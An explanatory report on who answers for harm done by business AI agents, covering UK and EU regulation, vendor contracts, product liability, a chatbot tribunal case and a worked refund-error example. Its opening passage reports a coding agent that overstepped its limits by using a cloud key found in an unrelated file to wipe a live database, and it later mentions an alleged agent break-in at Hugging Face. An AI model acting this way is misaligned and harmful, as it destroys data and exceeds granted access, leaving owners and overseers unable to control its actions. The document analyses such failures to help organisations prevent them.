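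Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes a real incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In late April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when it had trouble with a credential. While trying to fix the problem, it found a key to PocketOS's cloud hosting in an unrelated file and used the key to wipe the storage holding the live database.

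Four parties could have prevented the deletion. The model's developer could have built a more cautious model, which might have stopped for confirmation. Cursor could have required approval before the agent deleted anything. The cloud provider could have asked for confirmation, and PocketOS could have kept the key out of the agent's reach. Each could reasonably say that one of the others should have prevented it. Brinsa objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word doesn't explain how the agent got the power to do harm.

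### The regulators' answer

British regulators don't let organisations that deploy agents pass on responsibility for what the agents do. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper rather than a policy statement, says an agent's autonomy doesn't remove an organisation's responsibility for complying with the law. Hodge's *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (2026) reports that the ICO repeated the point for personal data in October, and Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA did so for firms and their senior managers in November.

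Holding the deployer responsible has a large practical advantage for customers, who need to find only one company. The deployer also decided to use the agent, saves money by using it, and can choose a different supplier. If it could blame the vendor, it would have less reason to choose carefully.

But being answerable doesn't give a firm the means to prevent harm. Gardhouse and colleagues note that in the US, software providers shifted risk management to their users, and warn that this works badly when users lack practical control. Firms may also be unsure what regulators want from them. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complains in Investment Week (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026) that firms can learn little about what the FCA expects from its findings on good and poor uses of AI. Six days later, the FCA published its expectations for agents, which address part of his complaint.

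#### When the deployer can't see inside

If the vendor won't show the retailer the agent's instructions or say which model it uses, IMDA advises asking for disclosures about the agent's abilities and data handling, and for technical features such as narrowly scoped keys, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool calls. If the vendor can't supply these, the retailer should consider another product, build its own, or give the agent a smaller job with less sensitive data.

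The retailer can also check results without seeing how the agent reached them. Companies told the DRCF that following every step of several agents' decisions was impractical, and asked for oversight to focus on outputs and outcomes. Checking results would work fairly well for refunds, because a payment that doesn't match the order shows up in the retailer's records. It would work badly for recruitment, because nothing in those records looks wrong when an agent wrongly rejects a good applicant. If a vendor won't disclose how its agent makes decisions, that is a good reason not to use the agent for recruitment.

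#### When two organisations' agents deal with each other

Suppose a customer's personal agent complains about a £45 lamp and accepts the refund agent's offer of £20 to settle the complaint. The customer later says they never agreed. The retailer is responsible for its own agent, but that agent may have done nothing wrong. The customer has no deployer's duties under the AI Act, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The company that supplied the personal agent may never have heard of the retailer.

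Albu reports that the FCA expects financial firms to work out how to confirm that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. Firms should also consider the liabilities they take on by accepting an agent's payment instructions. Companies at the DRCF's industry sessions wanted "Know-Your-Agent" checks, tiers of liability, and a clear "issuer of record" for each agent. These are mostly proposals. The DRCF paper acknowledges that customers may find it harder to tell which organisation to complain to, and suggests that "transparency agents" might one day keep an audit trail of dealings between systems.

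The rule that each deployer answers for its own agent is least useful here, because someone must first establish which agent was at fault. The retailer can avoid most such disputes by keeping the other agent's messages and having the customer personally confirm any settlement that gives up part of a claim.

### Dividing the work inside the organisation

IMDA divides duties among four groups. Senior leaders set the goals, the permitted uses and the limits on data. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent. Security teams set minimum protections and test them by trying to break in. Users follow the rules, attend training and report problems.

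PwC Singapore describes a more specific division of responsibility in IMDA's framework. A user chooses which research and analysis sections of an internal report to draft, and three agents working mostly in sequence find the material and write the draft. The retailer could adapt PwC's four roles.

| Duty | At PwC Singapore | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that the use is appropriate and that people oversee it properly | The use case owner, who remains accountable for responsible use | The head of customer service |
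| Advising on risks, access rights and controls | The technology risk management team | The security and data protection leads |
| Building the system, choosing the model and managing updates | AI Factory, PwC's in-house development team | The vendor, with a named employee who checks its work |
| Reviewing the output before anyone relies on it | The users and subject specialists | Clerks, for refusals and large refunds only |

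PwC's AI Factory monitors model changes and puts each one through a standard change process, so users don't have to notice that the drafts have got worse. The retailer has no AI Factory and could easily assume that the vendor does this work. The employee who checks the vendor's work should therefore be responsible for the nightly test complaints and have the authority to pause the agent when it fails them.

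The last row doesn't transfer well. At PwC, a person reviews every draft before using it, whereas most of the refund agent's payments take effect without review. Somebody at the retailer has to be answerable for the errors in those payments, and it can't be a clerk who never saw them. It should be the head of customer service, who accepted the £50 limit. (PwC's account also gives no figures, so it shows how the company assigned the roles but not how well people perform them.)

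The retailer can test its division of duties by asking a few people separately who would turn off the agent on a Saturday night, who would tell the customers, and who would call the vendor. If people give different answers, or name a team instead of a person, the retailer hasn't finished assigning those duties.

### What to settle in the contract

IMDA advises organisations to settle security, performance guarantees and data protection in their contracts, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. The retailer's contract with the vendor should cover at least these subjects.

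| Subject | What to ask for | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The complete trace of any complaint within two working days, including the model version | The retailer can't show whose mistake it was |
| Security | Separate, narrow credentials for the agent; prompt notice of any break-in | An attack on the vendor reaches the retailer's orders |
| Changes | Notice before any change to the model, instructions or tools, and time to test it | The agent's behaviour changes overnight |
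| Incidents | A contact who answers at any hour, preserved evidence and help with finding the cause | The vendor restores the old version and the evidence disappears |
| Money | A fixed credit for breaking these terms, and a liability cap that fits the possible loss | The retailer proves the breach but recovers almost nothing |

A clause on changes might read:

> The supplier will give 14 days' written notice before it changes the model, the instructions or any tool, and will let the customer test the new version first. The customer may stay on the old version for 30 days after the change. If an urgent security fix makes this notice impossible, the supplier will tell the customer within 24 hours of making the change.

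The vendor can promise this only if the model's owner gives it enough notice, so the retailer should ask to see what the owner has promised the vendor. A small shop may have to accept standard terms, but it can still compare vendors on these points and set the agent's limits to account for what the contract lacks. For example, if the vendor can change the model at any time, £50 may be too high a limit for unreviewed refunds.

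### When the deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer becomes the provider of a system, with much heavier duties, if it changes the system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The retailer would do this if it used a vendor's complaints agent to shortlist job applicants. From 2 December 2027, it would have to manage the system's risks, write the technical documentation and show that the system conforms to the Act.

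The original provider holds much of the information the new provider would need for this. The Digital Omnibus amended Article 25(2) to address that, and took effect in late July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the original provider must now supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose the system's known limitations and ways of failing, and give targeted technical access, including for testing. But it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for a high-risk use.

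Combined with the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the result depends heavily on how the vendor describes its product.

| What the vendor says | Provider of the recruitment agent | Help from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| The agent suits any business task | Probably the vendor | The vendor has the provider's duties itself |
| The agent is for complaints, with no mention of high-risk uses | The retailer | The vendor must cooperate |
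| The agent is for complaints, and nobody may adapt it for high-risk uses | The retailer | None required |

A careful vendor will choose the wording in the last row because it keeps the product out of the high-risk class and removes the vendor's duty to help anyone who ignores the warning. The retailer would then have all the provider's duties and perhaps none of the documents, so it should buy a product made for recruitment instead.

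### Liability for harm

The best-known early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's website chatbot told him he could book a full-price flight and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel, so the airline refused to pay. It argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

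Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page of its website. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. So a retailer whose agent promises a refund probably can't avoid liability by citing its terms and conditions. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that gave information, not an agent that took actions. The tribunal also didn't decide whether Air Canada could recover the money from whoever supplied the chatbot.

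American consumer law seems to be moving the same way. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that liability under consumer protection law extends to the actions of autonomous agents, though criminal hacking laws may not reach as far.

In the EU, an individual who suffers harm may soon be able to claim directly from the companies that made the agent. The new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it wasn't careless. It can also be liable for defects caused by its later updates, as can the maker of a defective component, such as a model. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. They can also presume a defect when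 one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and loss of data not used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a customer who got £20 too little couldn't claim under it. If the agent told a customer that a lamp with a cracked base was safe and the lamp then started a fire, the customer might have a claim against the vendor. The retailer could also count as a manufacturer if it sold the agent under its own name or substantially modified it. Companies can't claim under the directive, so the retailer couldn't use it to recover its own losses.

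A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's fault, but the Commission has withdrawn it. The AI Act itself gives individuals no right to sue, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, so an applicant whom an agent wrongly rejected would have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination or data protection.

A US court is considering whether a developer is liable for what its agents do to outsiders. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The case is less than three weeks old, and the allegations remain unproven. Even a clear ruling would not resolve the many hands problem, because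 OpenAI developed the model, built the agents and ran them itself.

### Blaming the person who clicked "yes"

A company under pressure to name someone responsible for an agent's action may choose the employee who approved it. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, argues that talk of autonomous AI hides the human work behind these systems and exposes the workers to liability. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a worker a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for a system they had little control over.

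In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been distracted by a phone, but they also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers and its failure to guard against complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

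A clerk who approves a bad refund is unlikely to be sued, since the customer's claim is against the retailer, but could still lose their job. Whether that is fair depends on what a careful person could have done with the same time and information. The errors the retailer plants in the queue help show this. If clerks catch only a quarter of them, missing an error is the normal result of the design, and whoever designed the process should be held responsible. But a clerk who approves a refund without opening the photograph, when all the other clerks open it, should have to explain why.

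The retailer should write down who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. Clerks are responsible for reading the case and recording an honest decision. The head of customer service is answerable for how many cases each clerk gets, what the screen shows and how many errors get through. Clerks also need the power to stop the agent, because someone who can only approve or refuse one refund at a time can't be answerable for a fault that affects hundreds of them.

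### A worked case: 300 wrong refunds

On a Monday night, the vendor moves the refund agent to a new model without telling the retailer. The new model handles most complaints well but often picks the wrong item when an order contains several. Over four days, the agent pays 300 wrong refunds, all below £50. It pays 180 customers an average of £25 too much and 120 customers an average of £15 too little. On Friday, someone in finance notices that refunds no longer match returned stock.

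The retailer is responsible to its customers. It owes the 120 underpaid customers a total of £1,800 and should pay them at once, without waiting to find out whose fault it was. They have no contract with the vendor and needn't know it exists. The other 180 received £4,500 too much in total. The law generally lets a company reclaim money paid by mistake, but the staff time and lost goodwill from chasing someone whose lamp arrived broken would outweigh the £25 recovered.

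The retailer also answers **to regulators**. The CMA tells businesses to act quickly when an agent's mistakes may break consumer law, especially if the agent deals with many people, and warns that they may have to compensate customers as well as pay a fine. The retailer would be in a much better position if it stopped the agent on Friday and paid everyone by Monday than if it spent a month arguing with its vendor. The AI Act's incident rules don't apply, because the agent isn't high-risk. Each payment and email went to the right person, so the retailer probably doesn't have to report a data breach, but it must correct the agent's inaccurate notes.

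The vendor answers **to the retailer** under the contract. If the contract requires notice of changes, the retailer can easily prove the breach from the version recorded in the traces. If it doesn't, the retailer has to argue that the agent failed to perform as promised, which is much harder when the agent still handles more than 92% of complaints correctly. The retailer's loss is the £4,500 plus about 30 hours of staff time at £20 an hour, or roughly £5,100 in total. The £1,800 isn't part of the claim because the retailer owed that money all along. Few companies would go to court over a loss of this size, so a fixed credit in the contract is worth more than a general right to damages. The vendor may blame the model's owner, but that dispute is between the two of them.

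The vendor will also ask why the retailer took four days to notice the fault. It affected 7.5% of complaints, so a nightly test of 50 realistic complaints would have had about a 98% chance of including an affected one on the first night. If nobody ran the tests, the head of customer service has to explain that to the board, along with the decision to let the agent pay up to £50 without review.

The clerk who audits 40 closed complaints a day would have seen about three of the wrong refunds on Tuesday. Suppose the clerk corrected two of them, missed the third and carried on, because the job was to correct individual cases. If nobody had told the clerk how many errors were too many, or whom to call, the retailer had not assigned the job of raising the alarm, even if it seems afterwards that the clerk should have done it.
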